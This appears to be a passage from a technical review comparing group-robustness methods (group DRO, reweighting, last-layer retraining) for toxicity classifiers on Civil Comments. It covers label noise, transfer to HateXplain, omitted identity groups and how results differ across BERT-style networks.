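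The main advantage of Jo and colleagues' method over group DRO is that it copes better with wrong labels. Group DRO can treat mislabelled examples as hard ones because both have high losses. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels for the bird photographs, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, while their method's fell only from 90.9% to 85.3%. This could be valuable for toxicity data, where many labels are doubtful, but disagreement between raters is less random than flipped labels.

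The main results for all three newer methods are given as worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy alongside it or in an appendix. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also reports the difference between the two. None of these comparisons covers ranking between identity groups, calibration within them or abstention, so they cannot show whether the methods avoid the trade-off. The worst-group figures are also not always comparable. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses four broad groups that pool all eight identities, so good results on comments about women could hide poor ones on comments about Muslims.

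### Transfer to other comments and identities

A classifier that does well on Civil Comments may fail on another site. Surana applied the ERM model, without further training, to 1,924 social media posts from HateXplain, and its AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564. BPSN AUC was also close to 0.5, so the model's scores separated the two labels hardly better than chance.

Part of the fall may come from a change in the definition of toxicity. HateXplain labels posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and Surana counted only hate speech as toxic, so offensive posts that Civil Comments raters would call toxic count as harmless. But this is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If half of the posts counted as harmless were offensive, a classifier that recognised all abuse perfectly but could not tell hate speech from offensive posts would still have an AUC of 0.75. Surana attributes the result to the difference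 between news comments and social media posts.

Surana transferred only the ERM model, so the test does not show whether reweighting or group DRO would have done better. Performance has dropped less in other transfers. Kivlichan and colleagues' models, trained on Wikipedia comments, still had an AUC of about 0.8 on Civil Comments.

The identities that matter on a site can also differ from those in the training labels. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that group DRO is not guaranteed to help a group missing from its objective. For any division of the data into groups, there is at least one group whose omission means that either ERM already has the lowest possible worst-group loss on the remaining groups, or some group DRO solution has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group.

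They also tested this problem on Civil Comments by revealing only one identity and then measuring worst-group accuracy across all identities. Group DRO reached 66.7% when the known identity was Black people, 63.3% for Muslims and 62.9% for LGBTQ people. MARLA reached 65.2% to 66.8%, lower than its 71.6% with no identity labels. They chose the model by its worst-group accuracy on the known identity's comments or, when no identity was known, by its accuracy on the worse of the two toxicity labels. Choosing a model for one identity may therefore have lowered accuracy on the others, although the two tests may differ in other ways.

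### Evidence from other networks

Surana's results come from DistilBERT, and how much a fairness method helps can depend on the network. Yang and colleagues tested several language models on Civil Comments with identity labels available.

| Network | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.2% | 69.7% |
| RoBERTa | 63.1% | 68.2% |
| DistilBERT | 59.6% | 67.6% |
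| GPT-2 | 14.7% | 51.9% |

Last-layer retraining helped every network, but it improved DistilBERT more than twice as much as it improved BERT. If other fairness methods behave similarly, Surana's use of DistilBERT may make their benefits look larger than they would be on BERT.

More pretraining did not reliably help. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on much more text, had lower worst-group accuracy under ERM. The amount of pretraining data mattered much more for images. On the bird photographs, one type of ERM network's worst-group accuracy rose from 51.2% to 82.7% when its pretraining set grew from 1.2 million to 3.6 billion images.

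Yang and colleagues did not compare reweighting and group DRO across these networks, and they measured only worst-group accuracy. The networks date from 2018 and 2019 and are far smaller than the language models companies now use for moderation.
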